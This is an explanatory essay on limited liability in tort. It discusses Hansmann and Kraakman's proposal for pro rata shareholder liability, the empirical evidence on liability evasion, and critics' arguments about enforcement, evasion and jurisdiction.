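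These share prices are weak evidence about the effects of limited liability in tort, because shareholders in 1929 had very few large tort claims to escape. Weinstein searched for class actions in tort, in which many victims sue together, against California companies between 1900 and 1928 and found none. None of the debates over the new code that he read mentioned torts. Six utilities and oil companies with little tort liability would show almost no gain whether or not limited liability lets owners of more dangerous companies avoid paying for harm. The California evidence bears mainly on whether shares can trade under a pro rata rule. Evidence on whether limited liability lets owners avoid paying for harm has to come from companies with large tort risks.

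### Putting hazards into small companies

A company can limit how much accident victims collect from it by owning fewer assets. Hansmann and Kraakman use a taxi business as an example. If each taxi is worth 20 and a serious accident does 200 of harm, a company with ten taxis could lose all 200. If the owner instead puts the same taxis into ten separate companies, the accident costs the owner only 20. The owner then has a tenth as much financial reason to prevent it.

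Owners can also avoid liability for hazards that take decades to appear by dissolving the company first. Shareholders in a dissolved company commonly remain liable for its debts for three to five years, and usually only up to what they received when it closed. A worker who inhales a carcinogen may not fall ill for twenty years. If the owners have closed the company and sold its equipment piece by piece by then, the worker may have nobody to sue.

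Hansmann and Kraakman draw on a 1991 study by M. Lange of how companies in several industries responded to the risk of tort liability. Tobacco and hazardous waste companies put dangerous activities in separate subsidiaries, and companies in both industries openly said they wanted to avoid tort liability. Philip Morris described its holding company as a way to insulate each business from the debts of the others. Chemical companies more often split up or shrank. After the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Shell announced it would hire independent contractors to ship crude oil.

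According to Hansmann and Kraakman, the economists Ringleb and Wiggins compared how fast small firms formed in more and less hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980 in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990). They found that the number of new small firms rose noticeably faster in the hazardous industries than overall industrial trends would predict. Ringleb and Wiggins concluded that companies were trying to escape liability, and that tort law might therefore be a poor way to control such hazards. Hansmann and Kraakman concluded instead that lawmakers should reconsider limited liability.

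The pattern is consistent with firms evading liability, but it doesn't establish that motive. Large companies may have had other reasons to buy hazardous services from specialists, and new regulations may have burdened small firms less. Ringleb and Wiggins also did not report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. A subsidiary would suggest that a parent was protecting its own assets, while an independent firm might have entered because its owner had little to lose or because there was demand for the work. Hansmann and Kraakman's statement that most of these entrants wanted mainly to avoid liability is therefore stronger than the comparison supports.

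The federal Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 regulated hazardous waste from its production to its disposal. The Superfund law of 1980 made owners and operators of contaminated sites pay to clean them up, even if the dumping had been legal at the time. These laws gave waste companies more reason to use subsidiaries, and Lange's examples suggest that many did. But Ringleb and Wiggins's data end in 1980, so the growth in small firms that they found cannot be a response to the Superfund law. Any effect of the 1976 law would have had only four years to appear.

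Akey and Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) comes closer to measuring how limited liability affects behavior. It uses the Supreme Court's 1998 ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods*, which held that a parent company does not owe cleanup costs under the Superfund law merely because it owns a subsidiary and supervises it in the usual way. The parent must have run the polluting plant itself, or there must be grounds for disregarding the subsidiary's separate legal existence. Federal appeals courts in some parts of the country had held parents liable more readily, so the ruling gave parents new protection there and changed little elsewhere.

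Akey and Appel found that toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent more at subsidiaries whose parents gained protection from liability than at other plants. These subsidiaries were investing less in equipment and processes that reduce pollution, as Shavell's model predicts when an owner has less to lose. They did not seem to be producing more.

This is stronger evidence than the count of small firms because the ruling changed the owners' liability and left the plants' other circumstances largely unchanged. The effect is modest, perhaps because environmental regulators, insurers and customers continued to restrain the plants. The evidence also concerns parent companies, which can order a subsidiary to install a filter. It supports making parent companies liable for their subsidiaries, but doesn't show how much a listed company would change if thousands of small shareholders became liable.

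### How often do victims go unpaid?

Schley argues that limited liability is a "phantom problem" because it is hard to find companies that failed to compensate the people they injured. In Schley's view, insurers, lenders, directors and officers want the company to stay solvent, and their precautions also protect potential victims. Schley adds that courts can already hold shareholders liable for wrongly leaving a company with too little capital. In 1992, Joseph Grundfest, a law professor whom Schley cites, called the evidence that limited liability makes companies much more willing to take risks "hardly overwhelming".

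Lenders and insurers restrain companies, but only up to the amount they could lose. Weinstein cites a survey by Robert Thompson, who found no case in which a court had made the shareholders of a publicly traded company pay its debts. Thompson also found that courts disregarded a company's separate existence more often for contract creditors than for tort victims, although most economic analysis supports the reverse.

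The Johns-Manville asbestos trust, which had spent its endowment by 1991 with most claims still unpaid, is a large counterexample to Schley's claim. If it had divided the endowment in proportion to the claims, each victim would have received about 22 cents on the dollar. This estimate leaves out the trust's later income, which would raise it, and the people who had not yet fallen ill, who would lower it. In 1995 the trust began to pay only 10 percent of the assessed value of each claim, and in 2001 it cut this to 5 percent. Asbestos claims drove dozens of other companies into bankruptcy, and many of them set up trusts that also paid only part of each claim.

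Asbestos could be an exception, and one very large industry-wide disaster does not establish that underpayment is common. But most unpaid harm does not appear in bankruptcies. When victims settle for what a company can pay, as Hansmann and Kraakman expect, the company's records show a settlement rather than an unpaid judgment, and nobody counts the shortfall. Victims of a small, uninsured company may not sue at all, because a lawyer paid a share of the damages has no reason to take the case. The absence of unpaid judgments is therefore consistent with limited liability doing either no harm or a good deal of it.

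In the bankruptcy of the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, creditors depended mainly on the owners' wealth outside the company. Members of the Sackler family, who owned Purdue, took about $11 billion out of it in the years before it filed for bankruptcy in 2019. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a plan that would have protected the family from opioid victims' lawsuits without the victims' consent. In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a replacement worth about $7.4 billion, most of it to come from the family. Creditors could reach the family's wealth because the owners were few, rich and at risk of lawsuits over their own conduct and the money they had withdrawn. This would seldom be true of a listed company's shareholders.

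Johnson & Johnson faced tens of thousands of claims that its talcum powder caused cancer, and it was rich enough to pay very large damages. In 2021 it moved the claims into a new subsidiary, which promptly filed for bankruptcy. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in January 2023 because the subsidiary could call on roughly $61.5 billion from its parents and so was not in financial distress. A second attempt failed later that year, and a judge in Texas rejected a third in March 2025. These rulings give Schley some support, since they kept a solvent company from using a subsidiary to limit its victims' options. But the first ruling depended on the parents' promise of money. A subsidiary left with little money would have had a stronger claim to be in distress, although victims might then have challenged the transfer.

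## The 1991 proposal for pro rata shareholder liability in tort

In 1991, Hansmann and Kraakman proposed that when a company cannot pay all the tort damages it owes, each shareholder should owe part of the shortfall, in proportion to their shares. The rule would apply equally to a taxi firm with one owner and a listed manufacturer with thousands. In the later Purdue and Johnson & Johnson cases, judges could stop particular attempts to limit what victims collected, but the law still let owners decide how much money to leave in a company, which the 1991 proposal was meant to change.

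### How limited liability distorts a business

Hansmann and Kraakman argue that limited liability also draws too much money into hazardous industries, besides making owners spend too little on precautions. Suppose the firm in the earlier example, worth 100, has a 1 percent chance each year of doing harm of 1,000. Before accident losses, it earns 3 a year more than its owners could earn elsewhere. Under limited liability, the owners' expected loss from an accident is only 1 a year, so they gain 2 a year on average by staying in business. The expected harm is 10 a year, so society loses 7 a year on average.

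Limited liability can also make firms too small. Suppose that each taxi in a fleet is worth 20 and has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that does 200 in harm. A company with nine taxis can pay at most 180, so its expected payments are 9 percent of 180, or 16.2. With a tenth taxi it can pay the full 200, and its expected payments rise to 20. The new taxi adds 2 to the expected harm but 3.8 to the company's expected payments, because anyone hurt by the other nine can now collect more. Owners therefore keep their companies small, and the industry has too many companies.

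The risk of a rare catastrophe can instead encourage a firm to grow too large. Suppose that a chemical company worth 100 has a 0.1 percent chance of doing harm of 10,000, and that expanding to a value of 150 would raise the chance to 0.3 percent. The expected harm would increase from 10 to 30, but the owners' expected loss would increase only from 0.1 to 0.45. Hansmann and Kraakman thought that firms would more often be too small than too large. But if a company can put each hazard in its own subsidiary at no cost, only the incentive to grow too large remains.

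Limited liability benefits small firms by sharing risk. An owner with everything invested in one business may give up useful work to avoid ruin. Hansmann and Kraakman answer that courts could reduce damages in such cases and that most small firms can buy insurance. They argue that a firm whose owners can neither insure it nor accept the risk may be surviving at its victims' expense. This argument is too harsh on some firms, because insurance premiums exceed the expected harm they cover. In 1984 about 27 percent of premiums went to insurers' costs, so covering an expected harm of 10 would cost about 13.7. A firm that earned 12 before accidents would be worth keeping but could not afford full cover. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that uninsured firms probably spend similar amounts on lawyers and bankruptcy.

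The proposal would also raise settlements. Hansmann and Kraakman imagine a firm with $10 million in assets and $50 million in insurance that does $150 million of damage. The victim has a two-thirds chance of winning at trial but can collect at most $60 million under limited liability. A trial is therefore worth $40 million on average, and the victim should accept an offer of $45 million. If shareholders were liable for the rest, a trial would be worth $100 million and the victim would refuse any lower offer. Firms would then have a reason to buy more insurance, even if no shareholder were ever asked to pay.

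### Why lenders would keep the present rule

Hansmann and Kraakman would keep limited liability for debts to lenders and other contract creditors, because these creditors can set their own terms and because limited liability makes lending cheaper. A bank that lends to a group's hotel subsidiary, for example, needs to study only the hotels, not the group's other businesses. If the bank wants more security, the parent company can guarantee the loan. In small firms, creditors may also be better able than the owners to bear a loss.

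Hansmann and Kraakman add that limited liability in tort can interfere with these arrangements. A company may divide itself into the subsidiaries that best isolate its hazards, even if a different division would let it borrow more cheaply.

### The liability date

Shares in a listed company change hands constantly, so the law needs a rule for which shareholders owe the excess damages. Suppose a company leaks a chemical into a river in March. In June its managers learn from test results that lawsuits are very likely. The first victims sue in September, and a court rules for them three years later. Ann owns a share in March and sells it to Ben in May. Ben sells it to Carla in August, and Carla sells it to Dan a year later.

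| Rule | Liability date | Who owes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | March | Ann | Slow harms have no single date, and former shareholders are never safe |
| Information-based | June | Ben | The parties may dispute when the managers knew |
| Claims-made | September | Carla | Ben can sell before anyone sues |
| Judgment | Three years later | Dan | Carla can pass the share to someone with no money |

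An occurrence rule is the hardest to evade, but it would be difficult to apply in cases like asbestos. Workers inhaled the fibers over ten or twenty years, so a court would have to divide the damages among everyone who had held shares during that time. A judgment rule is the easiest to apply, but it is also the easiest to evade, because shareholders could sell to people without assets before the judgment. If a share is worthless and carries a likely debt of $50, a solvent buyer would want to be paid about $50 to take it, while a person without assets would take it for a payment of almost nothing.

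Hansmann and Kraakman chose the information-based rule, which fixes liability at the earliest of three events: the victims file their claims, the managers learn that such claims are highly probable, or the company dissolves without a successor that has agreed to take over its debts. Managers could announce the date and accept responsibility on behalf of the current shareholders. If they did not, or chose too late a date, victims could ask a court to set one. Courts would resolve doubts in favor of the earliest plausible date, so shareholders would gain nothing by rushing to sell. Congress had dealt with a similar problem in banking by keeping sellers liable for sixty days.

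In the example, Ann owes nothing although she owned the share during the leak. If a hazard stays hidden for decades, most of the people who profited from it could sell their shares before the liability date. They would bear some of the cost only if buyers suspected the danger and paid less.

After the liability date, the shares could trade normally because new buyers would not owe anything for the old harm. But new and old shareholders would disagree about how to handle the lawsuit. Suppose the company has net assets of 100 and faces a claim for 300 that has an even chance of success. The victims offer to settle for 80. The new shareholders would keep 20 if the company settled and an average of 50 if it went to trial, so they prefer a trial. The old shareholders would owe nothing after a settlement but an average of 100 after a trial, so they prefer to settle. Hansmann and Kraakman would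 make managers protect the old shareholders, for example by buying insurance against the judgment after the accident, as the owners of the MGM hotel did after its fire. If the likely damages were too large to insure, an independent committee might have to negotiate the settlement.

### Funds, lenders and the transition

When a fund or holding company owns the shares, Hansmann and Kraakman would first collect from it, and then from its own investors if it could not pay. Investors in a diversified mutual fund would rarely have to pay, because no single assessment would exhaust the fund's assets. The rule would mainly affect investors in holding companies with little other property, like the shareholders of BancoKentucky. For simplicity, Hansmann and Kraakman would exempt people with diversified pensions, but not employees whose savings plans held mostly their employer's stock.

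The proposal would also rank a bankrupt company's contract creditors ahead of its tort victims, unless the company and its lenders agreed otherwise. Today unsecured lenders and tort victims share the assets in proportion to their claims. Suppose that a company has assets of 100, owes unsecured lenders 60 and causes 300 in harm. At present the lenders would get about 17 and the victims 83. Under the proposal the lenders would get 60 and the victims 40, and the victims could then claim the remaining 260 from the shareholders.

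The victims would be better off if the shareholders paid more than a sixth of that 260. If they paid about half, as the shareholders of failed national banks did, the victims would receive 170 in total. If the shareholders had no money, the victims would get less than half of what they get now. Hansmann and Kraakman accept this because they think shareholders are usually better placed than lenders to monitor and insure tort risks.

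The new rule would cover only claims filed at least two years after its adoption, which would give investors time to diversify and companies time to insure. Because the limit depends on when victims file, the rule could still apply to harm that a company had done earlier. Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*, later imagined an Illinois statute covering only torts committed at least five years after its enactment. This version would give investors clearer warning, but victims of slow diseases, such as those caused by asbestos, might not be able to use it for decades.

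### What an investor could lose

Hansmann and Kraakman thought that even a catastrophic judgment was unlikely to exceed a listed company's value by more than "a multiple of five". In their example, an investor with 5 percent of a $100,000 portfolio in such a company would lose $25,000. That figure includes the investor's $5,000 stake if the whole judgment is five times the company's value. If the excess damages alone are five times the company's value, the investor owes $25,000 on top of the lost stake, for a total loss of $30,000, or 30 percent of the portfolio.

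An investor with a fraction *w* of their portfolio in a company loses *w(1 + m)* of the portfolio if the company's excess damages are *m* times its value.

| Share of portfolio in the company | Loss if excess damages equal the company's value | Loss at 5 times its value | Loss at 20 times its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 2% | 6% | 21% |
| 5% | 10% | 30% | The whole portfolio |
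| 20% | 40% | The whole portfolio | The whole portfolio |

Hansmann and Kraakman assume the limit of five, and support it by arguing that courts would keep damages reasonable rather than with data on past disasters. Two of the worst cases fall within the limit. The unpaid claims against Johns-Manville in 1991 were about 3.5 times what the company had put into its trust, and the shortfall at the City of Glasgow Bank was about 3.5 times its reported equity.

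But the multiple also rises as the company's value falls. In another of their examples, a chemical plant kills 2,000 people and maims 8,000, causing damages of $10 billion. The subsidiary that owns the plant has $20 million and its parent has another $5 billion, so the excess damages are about equal to the parent's value. An investor with a $100 million portfolio, including $50,000 of the parent's stock, loses the stock and owes nearly $50,000 more, for a total loss of about 0.1 percent of the portfolio. If the plant had belonged to an independent listed company worth $20 million, an investor with $50,000 of its stock would have owed about $25 million.

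The assumption is therefore least reliable for small companies with very dangerous products. In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki (2026) expects new technologies, including artificial intelligence and virus laboratories, to make larger disasters possible, and the companies that use them to hold few assets. Investors could protect themselves by choosing bonds, diversified funds, or companies with enough capital or insurance. Hansmann and Kraakman also expected insurers to sell cover for whole portfolios.

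### Diversification and share prices

In 1967 the law professor Henry Manne argued that large listed companies with many small shareholders could not exist without limited liability, because rich people would not make small investments if every share put their entire fortune at risk. Easterbrook and Fischel extended this argument in *Limited Liability and the Corporation* in 1985. They expected shareholders under unlimited liability to spend more on watching their managers and each other. A share would be worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one, so the market could not settle on one price. This would also hamper takeovers, since the bidder is usually richer than the sellers. Managers would reject worthwhile but risky projects, because shareholders could no longer spread the risk.

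These problems come mainly from joint and several liability. Suppose an investor owns shares in 100 companies, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance a year of causing excess damages. Under joint and several liability, the investor has about a 10 percent chance each year of facing a claim for all of a company's excess damages. The chance would be 0.1 percent with shares in only one company, so diversification greatly increases the risk. Under a pro rata rule, an investor with 1 percent of the portfolio in each company would lose 6 percent of it if one company caused excess damages of five times its value. Each share would also carry the same liability regardless of who owned it.

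LoPucki, who prefers a different rule, agrees that pro rata liability solves the problems of diversification and of monitoring other shareholders. In *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, Hansmann and Kraakman (1992) noted that their main critics had stopped defending limited liability as necessary for share markets and now argued that pro rata liability would be impossible to enforce. The regular trading in American Express shares supports Hansmann and Kraakman's view that share markets do not need limited liability.

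Two parts of the older argument still apply. Shareholders would spend more on studying their companies' tort risks, but Hansmann and Kraakman regard this as a benefit, since managers would have to take those risks more seriously. Dangerous companies would also find it harder to raise money. Easterbrook and Fischel thought that limited liability increases the funds available for worthwhile projects, but LoPucki replies that it attracts extra money only because companies can leave others to bear some of their tort costs.

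Easterbrook and Fischel accepted that limited liability leaves victims with some uncompensated risk, but they expected this risk to be small because companies have their own reasons to insure. This is plausible for ordinary accidents. In 1990, however, an underwriter at the insurer Aetna told Hansmann and Kraakman that no company could buy more than $400 million to $500 million of liability cover outside specialty markets. Most of the 500 largest American companies bought less than $200 million.

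### Managers whom shareholders do not control

Small shareholders cannot tell a listed company how to run its plants. For this reason, Janet Cooper Alexander, a law professor who criticized the proposal in 1992, distinguished them from partners and parent companies. Hansmann and Kraakman rely on the share price to restrain managers, who may face a takeover if they let it fall.

They also argue that the objection would excuse shareholders from losses they already bear. Suppose that a company with net assets of $2 billion does $3 billion of damage. If shareholders should be excused from the last $1 billion because they did not control the managers, the same reasoning would excuse them from the first $2 billion, which also comes out of their investment. But losing the first $2 billion bankrupts the company and may put the managers out of work, while the last $1 billion does them no further harm.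 Any extra incentive from shareholder liability therefore has to reach managers before the accident, through the share price or their pay.

For a rare disaster this incentive may be weak. If a company worth $2 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing excess damages of $1 billion, its shareholders would pay an average of $1 million a year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, this lowers the company's value by $20 million, or 1 percent. Share prices often move more than that in a day. Excess damages of $10 billion would lower the value by 10 percent, which managers would be more likely to notice. Both calculations assume that investors know the risk.

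Hansmann and Kraakman also argue that even if managers ignored the new liability, investors would pay less for shares in dangerous companies, so fewer such companies would be founded. This would reduce the number of hazardous plants without making the remaining ones safer.

Hansmann and Kraakman consider it unlikely that unlimited liability would make managers too cautious, even though managers cannot spread their careers over many companies. They reason that the rule would mainly increase shareholders' losses after a bankruptcy. Bankruptcies would become more common only because victims would no longer accept such low settlements. Managers may well have retired before anyone sues over harms that take twenty years to appear.

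### Large shareholders and generous courts

The proposal would discourage investors from holding large stakes in dangerous companies. If excess damages were five times a company's value, anyone with more than a sixth of their wealth in the company would lose everything. Large shareholders often watch managers more closely than small ones do, and takeovers require someone willing to buy a controlling stake. Hansmann and Kraakman concede this may be a real drawback, but they expect it to be small and confined to unusually risky companies. Large shareholders could also use their influence to make the company safer, and legislatures could make takeovers easier in other ways.

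The size of this drawback is hard to judge. Carney cites research showing that large stakes are most common where shareholders have the most to gain from watching managers, so the rule might drive away large shareholders where they are most useful. The bank evidence also suggests that liability works best when it falls on owners who make the decisions, so a rule that spread ownership more widely could weaken its own effect on safety.

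Another objection is that courts award excessive damages, which limited liability at least caps. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that the cap is arbitrary because it protects a thinly capitalized company that deliberately dumps toxic waste, while a well-capitalized company may have to pay an excessive judgment in full. They argue that if damages are too high, lawmakers should reform tort law directly. They add that judges might be more careful if they knew that thousands of individual shareholders would have to pay.

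Hansmann and Kraakman would let courts award lower damages when the amount the firm cannot pay would fall on individual owners, especially those with most of their wealth in one firm, but not when it would fall on a parent company. This would reduce hardship and keep some large shareholders willing to invest. But shareholders would find it harder to predict what they might owe, and would have less reason to prevent harms for which courts would lower the damages.

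Carney objects that the proposal assumes, without discussion, that companies should pay even for harms they could not have foreseen. But a footnote in the proposal does address this, and accepts Alan Schwartz's view that victims should often bear the losses from such remote risks. The rule would then apply mainly to dangers that companies knew about or could have discovered.

### Why not insurance, officer liability or wider veil-piercing?

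Requiring companies to hold insurance or a minimum amount of capital would remove the need to pursue shareholders. But no single amount suits every company, and regulators would struggle to revise the requirements as technology changed. New York's taxi companies carried the legal minimum of insurance, which was usually a small fraction of the harm in a serious accident. A higher requirement could force companies to pay for insurance against losses that diversified shareholders could bear more cheaply.

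Hansmann and Kraakman would still use such requirements in particular industries, alongside shareholder liability. Their example is hazardous waste disposal, which in the 1970s consisted of many small, thinly capitalized firms. The 1976 waste law required minimum assets or insurance, and the Superfund law then extended liability to owners, customers and some lenders. According to Lange's study, the industry's firms became fewer, larger and better capitalized. Hansmann and Kraakman consider another legal scholar mistaken in thinking that Superfund had made firms smaller. Even if they are right, the effect of liability is hard to separate from the effects of the asset requirements and of new rules that made firms buy expensive equipment.

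**Liability for directors and officers.** Directors and officers make the decisions, and there are few of them to sue. In a small firm, the threat of liability would be a strong reason to insure. In a large firm, if excess damages were $1 billion, an officer with $5 million could pay only 0.5 percent of them. Cautious officers might resign or spend too much on safety. Others might take the job for a high salary, knowing that they could never pay the damages. Lawmakers could make officers liable only if they failed to buy adequate insurance, but this would not address risks that no insurer would cover.

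If tort victims were paid before lenders, banks would have to consider tort risks before lending, which could work well for small firms that cannot get insurance. Hansmann and Kraakman think shareholders who faced unlimited liability could negotiate this priority with their lenders wherever it made sense. However, shareholders without assets would have no reason to do so, and their victims most need another source of payment.

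Courts "pierce the corporate veil" when they disregard a company's separate existence and make its owners pay. Many scholars wanted courts to do this more often, especially to parent companies. Hansmann and Kraakman object that companies would restructure to avoid any partial rule. If parents were liable only for subsidiaries they owned completely, they could sell 5 percent of each one. If the rule covered majority shareholders, a parent could keep control with 49 percent. They also criticize a 1967 proposal to make shareholders liable in companies with 25 or fewer shareholders, because it would encourage companies to have 26 shareholders.

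Hansmann and Kraakman expected shareholders of listed companies to pay very rarely, and thought that in practice the rule would affect mostly parent companies and the owners of small firms. They included listed companies mainly because parent companies and small-firm owners could otherwise escape liability by selling some shares to the public. LoPucki, by contrast, would make only the people who control a company liable, so small investors would owe nothing.

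### What the authors left open

Hansmann and Kraakman concluded that defenders of limited liability should have to justify it, but they did not claim to have proved that their own rule was better. They thought three objections had merit: owners might evade the rule, courts in other states or countries might not enforce it, and limited liability might restrain courts that award too much in damages. They considered none of these serious enough to justify keeping limited liability, though they lacked the detailed studies needed to be sure. In their 1992 reply on capital markets, they wrote that they were not "unqualified advocates" of the rule and that its drawbacks might outweigh its benefits. They also wanted to compare it with direct safety regulation, which might prevent the same accidents without holding shareholders liable afterwards.

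Carney points out that Hansmann and Kraakman gave no evidence for their belief that the rule's extra administrative costs would be smaller than the harm it prevented. LoPucki cites an estimate by the law professor Michael Simkovic that American business owners shifted $4.3 trillion of risk and loss to third parties in 2017, about a fifth of national income. Even if this figure is right, it does not show how much of this risk and loss a pro rata rule would return to owners, or what the rule would cost to enforce.

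## Could owners escape? Evasion, collection and jurisdiction

In 1991 Hansmann and Kraakman thought that evasion was probably a more serious problem with their rule than any harm to share markets. Unlimited liability would end the cheapest way to avoid liability today, which is to put a hazardous business in a subsidiary with few assets. But owners could still arrange for the shares to belong to someone who cannot pay. They might hide their own property, give their shares away, or sell the company to someone with little else to lose, who would buy it with borrowed money. A large company might also sell its dangerous operations piece by piece to such people.

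### Hiding property and giving away shares

An owner who fears a judgment can put the house in a spouse's name, move savings into a pension or give the shares to a trust for the children. Hansmann and Kraakman expected few shareholders of listed companies to bother, because each keeps only a little of their wealth in any one company. Owners of small firms have a stronger motive, but their banks usually make them guarantee the firm's loans, so they need to keep property that creditors can reach. Courts can also undo transfers made to cheat creditors.

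The argument about banks is weaker than it looks. Suppose an owner has a house worth 300 and guarantees a loan of 250 with a mortgage on it. If the firm fails and repays nothing, the bank is well protected, but accident victims can reach only the remaining 50. State law has also made it easier to shield assets in advance. In 1997 Alaska began to let people put property into a trust that benefits them but that most later creditors cannot reach, and many other states followed. Courts can often undo a transfer made after an accident, but seldom one made years before.

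Investors could also escape liability through trusts, according to LoPucki's *The Death of Liability* (1996). The beneficiaries of a trust do not owe its debts, so an investor could keep each shareholding in a separate trust. Congress could make beneficiaries liable, but many of them are children or people who cannot manage their own affairs. If Congress exempted those beneficiaries, their trusts would become the obvious place to keep risky shares. A statute could instead make whoever gave the shares away liable, as courts did when bank shareholders gave stock to their children.

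### Buyers with little else to lose

Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that there are many "high rollers", their term for people who buy hazardous companies with borrowed money. To take over a chemical plant, such a person would need enough money to attract lenders but little other property. They would also have to accept a real chance of bankruptcy, know how to run the plant or supervise those who do, and not mind owning a business designed to leave its victims unpaid.

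How much money a buyer needs depends on what the business owns. Suppose a chemical plant and an oil tanker are each worth 100 to their owners. The plant's equipment is useless elsewhere and would fetch 40 in a forced sale, so lenders might advance 40 and the buyer would have to put up 60. Any shipping company could use the tanker, so lenders might advance 90 and the buyer would have to put up only 10. The tanker's owner would also have less to lose in an accident. Hansmann and Kraakman concede that shipping, trucking and hotels are more exposed to this kind of evasion, but standard equipment is easier for regulators to inspect. In extreme cases, courts could treat the loans as shares and make the lenders liable too.

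Oil companies had already begun to try something similar with their cargoes. Hansmann and Kraakman cite a July 1990 newspaper report that one international company was placing title to some of its cargoes with a firm controlled by Marc Rich, a fugitive trader in Switzerland. A Texas trader offered refiners the same service starting at 20 cents a barrel, and planned to move to Switzerland to keep his property out of reach of American courts. At that price, a refiner would pay $200,000 to avoid owning a million barrels at sea. One trader could do this for many refiners, so a shortage of people willing to take such risks offers little protection when they only have to own something on paper.

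A company with 100 tankers might also sell each one to a different person and hire it back. Suppose each tanker causes expected spill damage of 2 a year, which its new owner could never pay, and separate ownership adds 1.5 to the yearly running cost. The sale then saves 0.5 a year. Hansmann and Kraakman would require each tanker to carry enough insurance to make the sale unprofitable. In this example, insurance covering just over a quarter of the expected damage would be enough. Legislators could also make the companies that produce or buy the oil liable for spills, whoever owns the ship.

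LoPucki thought computers would make contracts so cheap to manage that large companies might dissolve, and that a factory with 10,000 workers could become 10,000 separate businesses. Thirty years later this has not happened, and Walmart and Amazon each employ more than a million people. But companies contract out particular risks. Amazon, for example, relies on thousands of small delivery firms to drive its vans.

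Public opinion also restrains large companies. *The Death of Liability* recounts that a $100 million subsidiary owned the *Exxon Valdez*, yet the parent accepted responsibility for the spill within a day. LoPucki thought that trying to hide behind the subsidiary would have been futile and probably counterproductive. A company that had sold the ship to a stranger years earlier could more easily have stayed silent.

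Hansmann and Kraakman argue that evasion under unlimited liability should be compared with the evasion that limited liability already permits. Setting up a subsidiary costs very little, while finding a high roller and giving up control of a plant could cost a great deal. Fewer owners would therefore escape under unlimited liability, although each escape would waste more. This is plausible for a chemical plant, but nobody has measured either cost.

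### Grundfest's trade

Grundfest (1992) accepted the aims of the rule for the sake of argument but argued that it was impractical in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability*. As Hansmann and Kraakman summarize the argument, a listed company does not need a risk-taker who can run a chemical plant, because its risky shares would move to investors from whom courts could not collect, while everyone else held safer shares. Both groups could then use other financial contracts to get much the same mix of risk and return as before.

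*The Death of Liability* restates Grundfest's foreign version of this trade. An investor in Germany sets up a German company, which spends all its money on shares in one American company. If the American company causes more harm than it can pay for, the German company owes part of the excess damages but has nothing except worthless shares, and German law protects the investor from having to pay its debt.

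Suppose a share would be worth 100 under limited liability, and the new rule adds a 1 percent chance of having to pay 500.

| | American investor who can pay | German company with no other assets |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the share under limited liability | 100 | 100 |
| Average liability the holder would pay | 5 | 0 |
| Cost of setting up the German company, per share | 0 | 1 |
| Most the holder would pay for the share | 95 | 99 |

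If the American sells at 97, each side gains 2. Victims lose 5 on average, of which 4 goes to the two traders and 1 to the people who set up the company. If enough such companies compete for the shares, the price rises to 99. The new rule then lowers the share price by only 1, although the expected harm to victims is 5, and managers feel only a fifth of the intended pressure. Grundfest argued that, in general, liability can never lower a share's price by more than the cost of the cheapest way to avoid it. American savers could take part by buying shares in the German company.

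Grundfest also described ways to escape liability that don't rely on foreign investors. A company could replace most of its shares with convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares, or with warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. An investment bank could set up a fund that held only one company's shares and raised money by selling debt and options. Many small shareholders might also owe too little to be worth suing.

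Hansmann and Kraakman reply that replacing shares with convertible bonds only concentrates the liability on the remaining shareholders. If a company with shares worth 100 causes excess damages of 500, its shareholders owe 5 for each 1 of stock. If it first replaces nine-tenths of the shares with bonds, the remaining shareholders owe 50 for each 1. Victims lose nothing unless these shareholders cannot pay, and a court that suspected a scheme could count the bonds as shares. A court could also divide the one-company fund's liability among its investors according to how much each had put in. The Supreme Court similarly held a holding company's shareholders liable in the BancoKentucky case.

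The two sides also disagree about how easily investors and companies can use financial markets to avoid regulation in general. Grundfest's example is a Japanese rule that required insurers to make their annual payments out of current income. Insurers got around it by buying shares just in time to collect the dividends. Hansmann and Kraakman answer that the regulators could have stopped this by counting only dividends on shares held for at least six months. Their counterexample is American corporate tax. Companies can deduct interest but not dividends, which gives them a reason to replace shares with debt, yet they still pay large dividends and the government still collects the tax.

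### Keeping enough shareholders within reach

Hansmann and Kraakman considered foreign shareholders the hardest case. They suggested that in risky industries, such as drugs and chemicals, at least 60 percent of a company's shareholders should be investors from whom American courts could collect. These could be American residents, institutions with large or diversified assets in the United States, or investors from countries that had agreed by treaty to let American courts decide such claims. A company could avoid the requirement by buying a very large amount of insurance. The 60 percent figure was arbitrary, and they thought 50 or 80 might be better.

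Such a rule could deter harm better than it compensates victims. In the example, investors who can pay will hold their 60 percent of the shares only at a price of 95 or less. If all the shares trade at one price, the other 40 percent will also cost 95, so managers feel the full effect of the liability. Victims would still collect at most 60 percent of the excess damages. Companies would need a way to turn away foreign buyers once the limit was reached, but American airlines already have to keep foreigners' voting rights below a legal ceiling.

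To help victims collect more, Hansmann and Kraakman also considered charging all the excess damages to the shareholders whom the courts could reach. If foreigners beyond the courts' reach held 40 percent of the shares, each remaining share would owe 833 instead of 500, and an investor within reach would pay no more than about 91.70 for one. The company might then have to pay these shareholders higher dividends than the foreigners. Each investor's debt would again depend on who owned the other shares, a problem that pro rata liability was supposed to solve.

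Grundfest objected that the 60 percent rule might break treaties that promise foreign companies equal treatment, and that foreigners could avoid the rule by buying through an American investment company. Hansmann and Kraakman thought that denying foreign-owned companies a special chance to escape liability was not unequal treatment. They would count an investment company as American only to the extent that its own investors were American.

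LoPucki thought this rule unworkable, because the government would have to know in advance where all the money came from. Suppose someone holds $50,000 of Dow Chemical stock, owes $30,000 to a German investor and $40,000 to an American bank, and has no other property. It is hard to say whether this person holds the shares for the German. Investors could also lie about the source of their money. Some investors would therefore escape the rule, but it could still keep many index funds and pension funds among the shareholders.

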